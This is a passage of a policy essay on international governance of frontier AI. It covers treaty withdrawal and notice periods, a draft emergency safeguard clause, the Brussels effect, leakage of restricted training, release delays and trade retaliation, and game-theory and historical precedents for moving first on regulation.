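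The United States' withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty caused much less legal dispute. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles and required six months' notice to withdraw. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty stopped his government from developing defences against attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The treaty ended in June 2002. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not treat it as unlawful. A government could make almost the same argument for leaving an AI treaty, saying that a limit on training kept it from building defences against a rival's models.

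### What general law allows when the treaty is silent

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997. The UN Secretary-General took the view that withdrawal would need the consent of every other party, and North Korea remains bound today.

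A government that breaks a treaty in an emergency can also plead *necessity*. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states the government owes the duty to, or of the international community. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the plea. One of the commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After attempts to salvage the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

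Hungary was less successful when it pleaded necessity to defend its withdrawal from the Danube dams in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. It argued that the project endangered nature and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that a state's environment can be an essential interest, but found that the dangers were too uncertain to be imminent and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. A government that exceeded a limit on training because a rival might build a dangerous model in a few years would probably fail for the same reasons. Even when the plea succeeds, it excuses a breach only while the emergency lasts and does not end the treaty.

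Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a party leave after a *fundamental change of circumstances*, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Hungary also relied on this rule, citing the end of communism and new environmental knowledge, but the court rejected the argument.

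Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the treaty's members. But a government could hardly claim later that this change was unforeseen, because anyone who drafts such a treaty today can foresee it, as Finke does. The treaty itself therefore needs a rule for this case.

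### Where Finke's four months come from

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, imagines a treaty that caps the computation used to train a model. The NATO countries and China sign it, a few less advanced states do not, and the parties cannot switch off one another's chips. He asks when the parties should raise the cap and when one of them should be able to leave.

One survey covers eight treaty regimes on nuclear weapons, missile defence, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them defines the point at which it has achieved its aim and should end. Most of their exit rules deal only with a party that wants to leave a treaty before its aim is achieved.

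Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. *Accuracy*: whether the condition reflects the real level of risk, even if companies try to manipulate it.
2. *Sovereignty*: whether governments keep enough control to be willing to sign and comply.
3. *Verifiability*: whether everyone can tell when the parties have met the condition.
4. *Precedent*: whether similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

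Progress in safety research and in society's ability to withstand AI-related shocks scores best on Finke's accuracy test, but experts disagree about how to measure that progress. A fixed end date is easy to verify but does not reflect risk. OpenAI has proposed a similar test for companies. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits for AI far more capable than people, which they could loosen as confidence in safety grew.

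Finke's own proposal is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that dislikes the cap could therefore easily escape it by refusing both the conditions and the extension.

A party could also leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives this figure from a scenario in which an outside state has acquired enough chips to train a model at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. A party that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the outside state could start training.

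The calculation depends on how quickly the party reacts. If *B* is the outsider's building time, *D* the delay before the party discovers the project and gives notice, and *N* the notice period, then the party can start training no later than the outsider only if

*D* + *N* ≤ *B*.

With *B* at four months, a four-month notice period works only if there is no delay in detection. If intelligence agencies took two months to confirm what the outsider was building, the notice period could be at most two months. But Finke also gives 12 months as the fastest *planned* building time for a gigawatt-scale data centre. With that figure and the same delay, the treaty could require ten months' notice. The four-month result therefore comes mostly from choosing the fastest case on record and assuming immediate detection.

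The scenario also assumes that the parties can't stop the outsider from getting the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter and detect such projects. Finke accepts that good monitoring of computing power would weaken his case for keeping the period short. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

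A more serious problem is that a short notice period, which protects the parties against outsiders, also makes them less secure against one another. If the United States left to get ahead of China, China would have little time to respond, and it would have reason to prepare for this from the day it signed.

Finke adds that four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Most of those agreements therefore require longer notice. The comparison shows that governments have accepted periods this short, but not that four months would suit a treaty on AI.

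### Exit terms in draft AI treaties

Published drafts for a treaty on advanced AI differ widely on how long a departing state should wait.

| Treaty or draft | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Use or special terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Extraordinary events | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
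| Chemical Weapons Convention | Extraordinary events | 90 days | Never used |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Extraordinary events | 12 months | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | None needed, after the first three years | 12 months | United States, twice |
| Council of Europe AI convention | None needed | 3 to 4 months | No party may attach conditions except on federal matters |
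| Miotti, 2023 | Extraordinary events | 6 months | Yearly review of the thresholds |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Extraordinary events | 12 months | State must give up or disable its AI chips |
| Finke, 2026 | Extraordinary events | 4 months | Agreement ends after five years unless extended |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), proposes the strictest terms. The draft would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), parties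 would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against them.

Under this treaty's terms, a state that left would not regain the freedom it had before joining. Scher and colleagues want this because they fear that one country's exit would start a race that ends in human extinction. They acknowledge that the terms go beyond the withdrawal provisions they found in earlier treaties. The terms also depend on the departing government's cooperation. If it kept its chips, the other states would have to accept this or use force. The UN Charter generally permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and many states reject self-defence against a threat that is not yet imminent.

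### Easy exit and restraint

Governments sign a treaty more readily if they can leave when it stops serving them. The United States and China would be especially cautious about agreeing to limit AI, since neither can be sure what the technology will do in five years. But if leaving is easy, each party will be less confident that the others will match its restraint.

A long notice period can ease this conflict. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the theory that withdrawal clauses work as insurance for governments that join, while long notice protects them from sudden opportunism by others. The Paris Agreement gives this idea some support. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's terms prevented it from leaving until November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined,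 so the country was outside for only 107 days. A gap that short makes little difference to emissions, but it could be long enough for a developer to train a new frontier AI model.

Strict exit rules can also lead governments to stay and cheat. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret weapons programme that breached it, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin later admitted. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, instead of withdrawing. Inspections therefore matter at least as much as the length of the notice period.

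A workable AI treaty could combine a long notice period for withdrawal with a fast procedure for changing the limits. Twelve months' notice would be reasonable, provided that inspections continued until the last day. If an outsider was about to overtake the parties, they could meet within days and vote to raise the limits for all of them. This would address Finke's scenario without letting one party withdraw alone at four months' notice.

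### A draft safeguard clause

Neither withdrawal nor a higher cap helps a government that has to stop a dangerous model this week. For that it needs a safeguard clause, which could read as follows in plain words:

1. *Trigger.* A party may restrict or suspend a frontier model if the model is causing serious harm to life, health, public security or essential services, or could soon do so, or if its developer has lost control of it. Harm to the party's own AI companies is not a reason.
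2. *Evidence.* For the first 14 days, the party needs credible evidence, such as a documented incident or a test that others can repeat. After that, it must show a clear and serious risk. The developer's home state must ensure that the developer hands over relevant test results within 48 hours of a request.
3. *Scope.* The party must choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and treat domestic and foreign models alike. It may act only against development, supply or use on its own territory. It may not use this clause to exceed the treaty's limits on training.
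4. *Notice.* Within 24 hours, the party must tell all other parties which model it has restricted, why, who may lose access abroad and what would end the measure. It may give sensitive technical details to the reviewers alone. If it asks the developer's home state to act as well, that state must answer within five days.
5. *Review.* An independent technical panel hears the party, the developer and any affected state, and decides within 14 days whether the evidence is sufficient. The measure stays in force until then. If the panel finds the evidence insufficient, the party must lift the measure within three days.
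6. *Expiry.* The measure ends after 90 days, even if the panel has not reached a decision. The panel may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only after examining up-to-date evidence.

The rising standard of evidence, the duty to hand over test results and the fixed expiry draw on Europe's experience with maize and personal data. The five-day deadline comes from Scher and colleagues, whose draft gives a party accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

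Under this clause, the United States would have had to notify other governments of the Fable 5 order by 13 June 2026, and the panel would have ruled by 26 June. Anthropic could have shown the panel that weaker models wrote the same exploit, and American officials could have presented any secret intelligence to the panel alone. The American government might refuse to let such a panel overrule it on national security. In that case the parties could make the panel's findings public but not binding, and keep the 90-day limit so that a government would have to defend a measure again to extend it.

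## What do one state's rules do to other states?

Even without a treaty, one country's AI rules affect people abroad who had no say in them. Developers may apply the rules worldwide, and other governments may copy them. But developers may instead move their work to a laxer country or not release a model in the strict one, and their home government may retaliate with tariffs. Researchers have measured some of these effects, such as delayed releases, but others, such as training moving abroad, are still only predictions.

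### How a rule spreads

The *Brussels effect* is the spread of one large market's rules abroad, because firms apply them everywhere or other governments copy them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012 to describe the EU's influence. She gave five conditions for it:

- *Market size.* The market is too valuable for companies to leave.
- *Regulatory capacity.* The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
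- *Stringency.* The rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise companies would already comply by following another country's rules.
- *Inelastic targets.* The people or things that the rule covers cannot easily move away. European consumers mostly stay in Europe, whereas investors can send their money abroad.
- *Non-divisibility.* Making one product for the whole world costs less than making a separate version for each market.

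For software, a lot depends on the last condition. Suppose the EU requires a developer to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and to label the images it produces. The developer tests the model once, so users in Brazil also benefit if it fixes a flaw. But it can easily switch the labels on for European users alone.

Some websites have responded to EU privacy law by changing what they show all visitors, but much of the protection has stopped at the EU's borders. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how popular sites behave when people visit them from different countries. Of 525 sites, 28% showed cookie banners everywhere, but many others showed them mainly to visitors in the EU. On average, the sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when visited from Germany and Spain than from countries outside the EU.

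Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this *de facto* effect, in which companies voluntarily apply EU rules abroad, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the rules. A government may copy a rule because it admires the rule, because the EU promotes it in international bodies, or because the EU applies economic pressure. Companies that already comply may also lobby for the same rule at home, so that local competitors have to follow it too. Siegmann and Anderljung found this last route demonstrated for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, although it is often cited.

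A copied law may also have less effect than its text suggests. More than a dozen countries modelled laws on the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which had led to little litigation even in Europe. India's data-protection law borrows much of the EU's vocabulary but not always its structure, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### The 2022 forecast for the AI Act

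Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast three months before the launch of ChatGPT, when the draft AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models. They thought companies would probably apply some of the high-risk AI rules worldwide, for example in medical devices and software that manages workers. They expected the bans to spread less, because a company can't export a compliant version of a product that the EU has prohibited. They also expected some governments to copy parts of the Act, and thought China and California were more likely to do so than the US Congress.

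The main part of the forecast cannot be checked before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Companies have since adopted practices that the Act requires for frontier models, but the EU may not be the reason. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025. However, leading developers had already promised such plans at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the Act.

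Legislatures have also converged on similar requirements. CSIS compared six American state bills with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine texts call for developers to write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce a model's risks.

The EU does not seem to have been the only model for these laws. California and New York based their computation threshold on President Biden's 2023 executive order, and South Korea uses the same figure, which is ten times the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU, but China's rules on generative AI took effect two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. They also point out that governments can pass similar laws because they are responding to the same problem.

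They expected Washington to have less influence than Brussels, because the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now thinks other countries would join an American system if the United States acted alone, according to The Economist. This is only one executive's prediction, but the United States has an advantage over the EU. Its order of June 2026 cut off users worldwide without any other government's agreement, while the EU can influence a foreign developer only as long as that developer wants European customers.

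### When the restricted work moves abroad

*Leakage* is the share of a restricted activity that moves elsewhere instead of stopping. Suppose a state hosts 30% of the world's frontier training and bans half of it, and 60% of the banned training moves abroad. The ban covers 15% of the world total, of which 9 percentage points move and 6 stop. If nothing else changes, the state's own training halves, but world training falls by only 6%.

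In general, if *s* is the state's share of world training, *b* the part it bans and *L* the leakage rate, then

world reduction = *s* × *b* × (1 − *L*) = 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.06.

The ban could still increase the danger if the training moves to a place with weaker safeguards. If all training was equally dangerous before the ban, and the training that moves becomes *r* times as dangerous, the ban removes 15 units of danger and adds 9*r*. With 60% leakage, the total danger therefore rises if moving makes training more than two-thirds more dangerous (*r* > 15/9, or about 1.67).

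The 60% is an assumption. No government has yet banned a large amount of frontier training, so nobody can yet measure how much would move. Economists' models of climate policy mostly put leakage well below half, but those models are about factories, and an AI developer can rent servers abroad much faster than a steelmaker can build a new plant.

A shortage of suitable data centres would slow the move at first. The Economist puts the average wait for a grid connection at three years in India and Britain, three and a half in Germany and South Korea, and two in the United States. A developer that left the United States in a hurry would have to find space in existing data centres.

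The type of rule also matters. A developer can avoid a ban on training within a country's borders by moving its servers abroad, but this doesn't exempt it from a rule that applies to the company wherever it trains, or from a condition for selling in that country.

Researchers could also leave, but nobody knows how many would do so because of a safety rule. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco almost a year after California's SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence that safety rules don't drive companies away, because SB 53 mostly requires plans and reports and so gives them little reason to move. A ban on their largest training runs would give them a much stronger reason.

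### Late and missing models

The evidence on release delays is better. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and Euronews (2026) gives 7% for the United Kingdom. Meta had the highest rate, with 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU. Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans to use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus through its web app.

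The researchers judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets. They inferred the causes from public sources, and the study has not gone through formal peer review. Companies may also have reasons to blame regulators. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of holding back products to make a political point, while the companies insist they are just being prudent.

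*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes most of the regulatory delays to EU data-protection law and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. Data-protection law may also explain the British delays, since the United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU. But the study ended before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, so it cannot show how developers respond to enforcement.

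In a survey by The App Association, a trade group, nearly 60% of small European technology companies said that regulation had delayed their products, but so did 44% of American ones, according to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. The survey relies on the companies' own accounts and does not show that any of them moved abroad.

According to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that people are not missing out when a company cannot guarantee that its product is lawful. His argument works if the company uses the delay in release to fix the product. It doesn't work if the company takes legal advice and releases the same product 71 days later, because Europeans have then waited without becoming any safer.

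A country can also lose access to a model because of a decision in the developer's home country. The Economist expects both the United States and China to restrict access to their models for economic and strategic reasons. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, asks what a cut-off would do to industry: "Are your factories going to still run?"

Most governments can't afford to build a national rival to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have each raised well over $100 billion. The Economist suggests that countries host open-weight models at home and also become large customers of American developers, which would then have a reason to lobby against cutting those countries off. A small or poor country would find it difficult to become a large customer.

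### American retaliation

A government may also use trade penalties to punish another state for its rules. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the US government to impose tariffs and other penalties if it investigates a foreign practice and finds that it is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. President Trump has relied on Section 301 more since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency-powers law.

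Brazil faces a US tariff partly because of its digital rules. On 15 July 2026, after a year-long investigation, the US Trade Representative imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods (USTR, 2026). One complaint was that Brazilian courts had secretly ordered American social media companies to remove content, according to GHY's *USTR Finds Brazil Trade Practices Actionable Under Section 301* (2026). But digital trade was only one of six grounds, which also included ethanol and illegal deforestation, so the tariff does not show how the US would have responded to the digital rules alone.

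The EU has faced threats for longer. Transport Topics reports that American officials accused it in December 2025 of ignoring their objections. By April 2026 the two sides were discussing the EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers large platforms, according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to threaten retaliation. In July, 25 members of Congress asked for trade investigations, according to Foo's *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (2026).

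On 24 July, the day after the Commission announced its fine against Google, President Trump said a Section 301 investigation would begin "immediately". He suggested "a substantial TARIFF" and promised that the EU's penalties would be "entirely reversed", according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. He does not seem to have followed through. Four months later, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a supportive column, was still urging him to open the investigation formally. In November his government proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, but citing excess manufacturing capacity, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

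Some governments have made concessions. Canada dropped a digital tax in June 2025, hours before it was due to take effect. ITIF reports that South Korea promised in a trade deal not to discriminate against American companies in its digital-services policy. South Korea can probably still regulate frontier models if it treats Korean and American developers alike. The EU promised in its 2025 trade agreement not to introduce "network usage fees", which would make large internet companies pay European telecoms firms for carrying their traffic. According to Townhall, a European Parliament committee was still considering changes in November that could allow the fees.

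The EU also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, originally due to apply from August 2026. It presented the change as making the rules safer and simpler, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*. American pressure may have contributed, but the EU also had its own reasons, since some member states were late setting up the authorities that would apply the rules. The duties for frontier models stayed in force, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule, nine days after Trump's threat. So far, there is little evidence that retaliation has weakened rules on frontier AI.

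A state may also provoke retaliation when its rules spread or when it tries to prevent leakage. ITIF wants to put pressure on the Digital Markets Act partly because other countries are copying it. Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade* reports that the US Trade Representative's office is considering whether the EU's carbon charge on imports, which reduces the incentive for factories to move abroad, harms American producers.

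### Who benefits and who pays?

Other countries can benefit from a safety rule without adopting it. If a developer fixes a flaw before releasing the same model everywhere, users in Kenya get a safer model too. A Kenyan hospital that does not use AI also benefits if the model becomes less useful to attackers. Foreign regulators can read published safety plans and test results for free. Incident reports help them less because companies send these to authorities in California or Brussels, and other governments do not automatically see them.

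| Effect | Who gains or pays | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safer models | Users and possible victims wherever the developer releases the same version | Expectation |
| Published safety plans and test results | Regulators and researchers everywhere | The plans exist; their effect on safety is an expectation |
| Shared incident reports | Governments that receive them | Expectation |
| Delayed or withheld models | People and firms in the strict market | Measurement of releases; judgement about causes |
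| Training moves abroad | The new host gains investment; people everywhere may face more risk | Assumption |
| Supply cut off by the developer's home state | Foreign users and the firms that depend on them | Observed in June 2026; further cases are an expectation |
| Cost of complying with foreign rules | Exporters, especially small ones | Mostly argument |
| Retaliatory tariffs | Exporters of unrelated goods and their American customers | Observed for Brazil, on mixed grounds; threatened for the EU |

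States with neither developers nor a large market have the least control over how other states' rules affect them. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) argues that Guatemalan companies will have to meet the EU's AI rules, which may require substantial investment, or give up the European market. It also argues that those companies will then lobby for similar rules at home. Guatemala's government could not credibly threaten tariffs in response, and few developers would change a model to keep Guatemalan customers.

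The immediate losses may be modest, because probably fewer than 10% of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI, according to Bengio and colleagues. The losses will grow if hospitals, banks and schools in these regions come to depend on foreign models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that developing countries will choose between foreign regulatory models mainly by how much each costs to adopt. Stricter states could lower that cost by publishing test results that smaller regulators can use directly and by sending those regulators incident reports.

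## Does moving first help or hinder an international agreement?

National rules can also change the international talks they precede. A government that restricts its own developers may show others that a rule works and that they can safely adopt it. It may also give away something it could have traded for restraint abroad. The result depends on how other governments respond, and two small game-theory models show why theory alone cannot settle the question.

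### Two games with different answers

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. In the tables, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

*Prisoner's dilemma*

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Assurance game*

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
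| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, B does best by racing, whatever A does. If A shows restraint, B gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if A races, B gets 1 instead of 0. A faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both showed restraint.

In the assurance game, B's best reply to restraint is restraint, which pays 4 instead of 3. B's government might fear an accident with its own models more than it values a lead. But if A races, B still does better to race, so the two countries can end up racing simply because they distrust each other. If B thinks that A will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to B and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). B therefore restrains only if

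4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

A removes this doubt by visibly restraining itself first. B then follows, and both get a payoff of 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A makes the same move, B races ahead and A gets 0.

CORE Econ's *Modelling the global climate change problem*, a chapter in an economics textbook, applies both games to the United States and China. It adds a third, *hawk–dove*, in which the worst outcome for each side is that neither restrains. Each country would then restrain if it were certain that the other would not, so each waits for the other to give in. A country that restrains first bears the burden alone. One that convincingly refuses to restrain can force the other to do so, but if both refuse, both get their worst outcome.

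A government can sometimes change the payoffs in the game. Suppose A restrains itself and also closes its market to products from countries that race. If this lowers B's payoff from racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma by more than 1, that payoff falls below 3, and restraint becomes B's best reply.

A can also make its restraint temporary. If A's law lapses after a year unless B has matched it, B gets a total of 5 over two years by racing (4, then 1) and 6 by showing restraint (3 each year). This works only if A can tell what B is doing and a one-year lead is not decisive, and both conditions are doubtful for AI.

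### Hoel's warning

Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy, where one country's emission cuts benefit all the others. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, modelled a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. Other countries then have less reason to cut theirs, so total emissions fall by less than that country's extra cut, and in some versions of the model they rise.

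Early emissions cuts can also weaken a later agreement. According to *Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004), Hoel found that the country that cuts first enters the talks in a weaker position, and that countries cut less in total than if it had waited.

Suppose countries A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If A has made no promises and talks fail, both race and get a payoff of 1. A deal on mutual restraint gives each of them 3, so both want it. But if A has already committed to restraint whatever happens, B gets 4 if talks fail, which is more than it would get from the deal. B will then sign only if A adds something worth at least 1, such as money or access to chips.

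Hoel's model leaves out the possibility that one country's example changes how others behave. Sturm and Weimann tested this with 120 economics students in groups of five, each playing the head of a country's delegation at a climate conference. In half of the 24 groups, one player, the leader, chose first and the others saw that choice before making theirs. Most leaders began with generous emission cuts, close to what was best for the whole group, but few followers did the same and most took advantage of the leaders.

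The experiment was a hard test for leadership because every player knew all the costs and benefits in advance, so the leader could not teach the others anything, and it could not penalise those who did too little. Governments often don't know what a rule will cost. Brandt (2003) shows in *Unilateral actions* that a country that discovers cuts are cheap can prove it by making them, and that others will follow if their own costs are similar. A published safety test could do the same for AI if it showed that testing a model took two weeks and caught a serious flaw.

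Brandt warns that the country that moves first tends to be the one most optimistic about how others will respond, so it will probably be disappointed. *Leadership and Climate Policy* (2021) finds that leadership makes the world worse off unless other countries reduce their own efforts only slightly or learn enough from the leader's technology.

Evidence from actual climate policy is more encouraging. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2023) conclude in *Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow* that a country that prices carbon makes others more likely to do so, partly through international organisations. But a government that copies a carbon price has not agreed to a treaty and can drop the price whenever it likes.

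*Climate strategies one step at a time or don't jump the gun* (2012), a post on the American environmental-law blog Legal Planet, suggests two ways a first move on climate might lead to a treaty. Carmakers may want to sell the same models everywhere, and visible action may convince other governments that a bargain is possible. The post admits that this is partly speculation, because nobody can run a controlled experiment. Past disputes over other technologies are the nearest substitute for one.

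### CFCs: a treaty after nine years

In March 1978 the United States announced a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which thin the ozone layer, in nearly all aerosol sprays. Sprays accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could replace the CFCs with cheap hydrocarbons or simple pumps. Canada, Sweden and Norway also banned CFC sprays. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, instead capped its capacity to produce CFCs and cut their use in sprays by 30%.

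At first, these early measures made agreement harder. In the talks that followed, the Americans and their allies proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the Europeans proposed a worldwide cap on production capacity. Each side was asking the other to adopt the measure it had already taken. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits. Meanwhile, growth in other uses of CFCs had offset most of the fall in their use in sprays.

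Three things changed in the next two years. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985. In September 1986 American producers, including DuPont, the largest, backed international limits because they expected stricter rules at home and did not want European rivals to escape them. Members of Congress also proposed restricting imports from countries that did not act.

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to stop trading in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. The trade ban made it costly for a country to keep producing CFCs outside the treaty. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0, and every UN member has since joined.

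CORE Econ attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to well-developed alternatives to CFCs. Such alternatives existed for sprays in 1978, but not for refrigerators. DuPont had shelved its search for a new coolant around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when it expected regulation, so the prospect of a rule helped to produce the substitute that made compliance affordable.

### Oil tankers: a common rule within 19 months

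In the 1970s, the United States asked other governments to require double bottoms on oil tankers, and they refused. In March 1989, the single-hull tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990, which required new tankers entering American ports to have double hulls and banned older single-hull tankers from those ports in stages.

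The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a similar rule in March 1992 for tankers ordered from July 1993. Unlike American law, the IMO rule also allowed other designs that the IMO considered equally safe.

Shipowners had a strong reason to want a common rule. A tanker stays in service for 20 years or more and may sail to Texas one month and Rotterdam the next, so an owner cannot fit a second hull for only some voyages. The United States was the world's largest oil importer, and few owners wanted a new ship that could not go there.

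The EU used the same method after the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002. In October 2003 it banned single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports and brought forward the phase-out date for other single-hulled tankers. The IMO tightened its own phase-out timetable that December.

### Foreign airlines: retreat and a weaker scheme

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 left emissions from international flights to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, which had not limited them a decade later. The EU decided in 2008 to include flights in its carbon market, and from January 2012 airlines had to hold permits for every flight to or from its airports. An airline flying from San Francisco to Frankfurt needed permits for the whole journey, including the part over America and the Atlantic.

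American airlines challenged the law, and the EU's highest court upheld it in December 2011. Foreign governments refused to accept the ruling. China told its airlines in February 2012 not to take part without permission, and India gave similar instructions. Airbus complained that China was holding up orders for its aircraft. In November President Obama signed a law that let his transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply with the EU law.

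The EU had already backed down. On 12 November 2012 the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" by suspending the charge for flights between Europe and the rest of the world while ICAO worked on a global scheme. Airlines still had to pay for flights within Europe.

ICAO adopted its scheme, CORSIA, in October 2016. It requires airlines to pay for projects elsewhere that are supposed to cancel out their emissions above a baseline, but not to reduce their own emissions. Countries could choose whether to take part until 2027. The scheme is much weaker than the EU's original law, but ICAO had produced nothing comparable in the 15 years before the EU acted. The threat that the EU would resume applying its law to flights to and from countries outside Europe probably helped.

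### Digital services taxes: a deal that never took effect

Large internet companies can earn a lot in a country while paying little tax there. Governments were discussing new rules at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, but France grew tired of waiting. In July 2019 it imposed a 3% tax on the digital revenue of large companies, most of them American. Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and others adopted similar taxes.

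The United States opened a Section 301 investigation into the French tax and in July 2020 announced tariffs of 25% on French goods worth $1.3 billion. It suspended them before collecting any money. In October 2021, 136 countries agreed on a plan that included a provision to tax part of the largest companies' profits in the countries where their customers are. Five European states promised to withdraw their digital taxes once this provision took effect, and the United States dropped its tariff threats against them.

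That part has not taken effect. Negotiators published a treaty text in October 2023 but missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. The treaty could not work without the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom kept their taxes, while Canada dropped its own under American pressure.

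The early taxes probably helped bring about the 2021 deal, because the US government wanted to get rid of them. But they could not create a Senate majority for a treaty that let foreign governments collect more tax from American companies.

### What separated success from failure?

| | CFC sprays | Tankers | Foreign airlines | Digital taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover | United States, 1978 | United States, 1990 | EU, 2012 | France, 2019, then others |
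| Market power | Large, with trade threats in the 1980s | Large, since ships needed American ports | Large, but several big countries resisted | Large, but exposed to American tariffs |
| Cheap substitute | Yes for sprays, later for coolants | Known design, dearer ships | No substitute for jet fuel, though permits were cheap | Does not apply |
| Industry wanted one rule | From 1986 | Yes | Yes, but a different one | Yes, to end the separate taxes |
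| Ready forum | UN Environment Programme | IMO | ICAO, with members divided | OECD |
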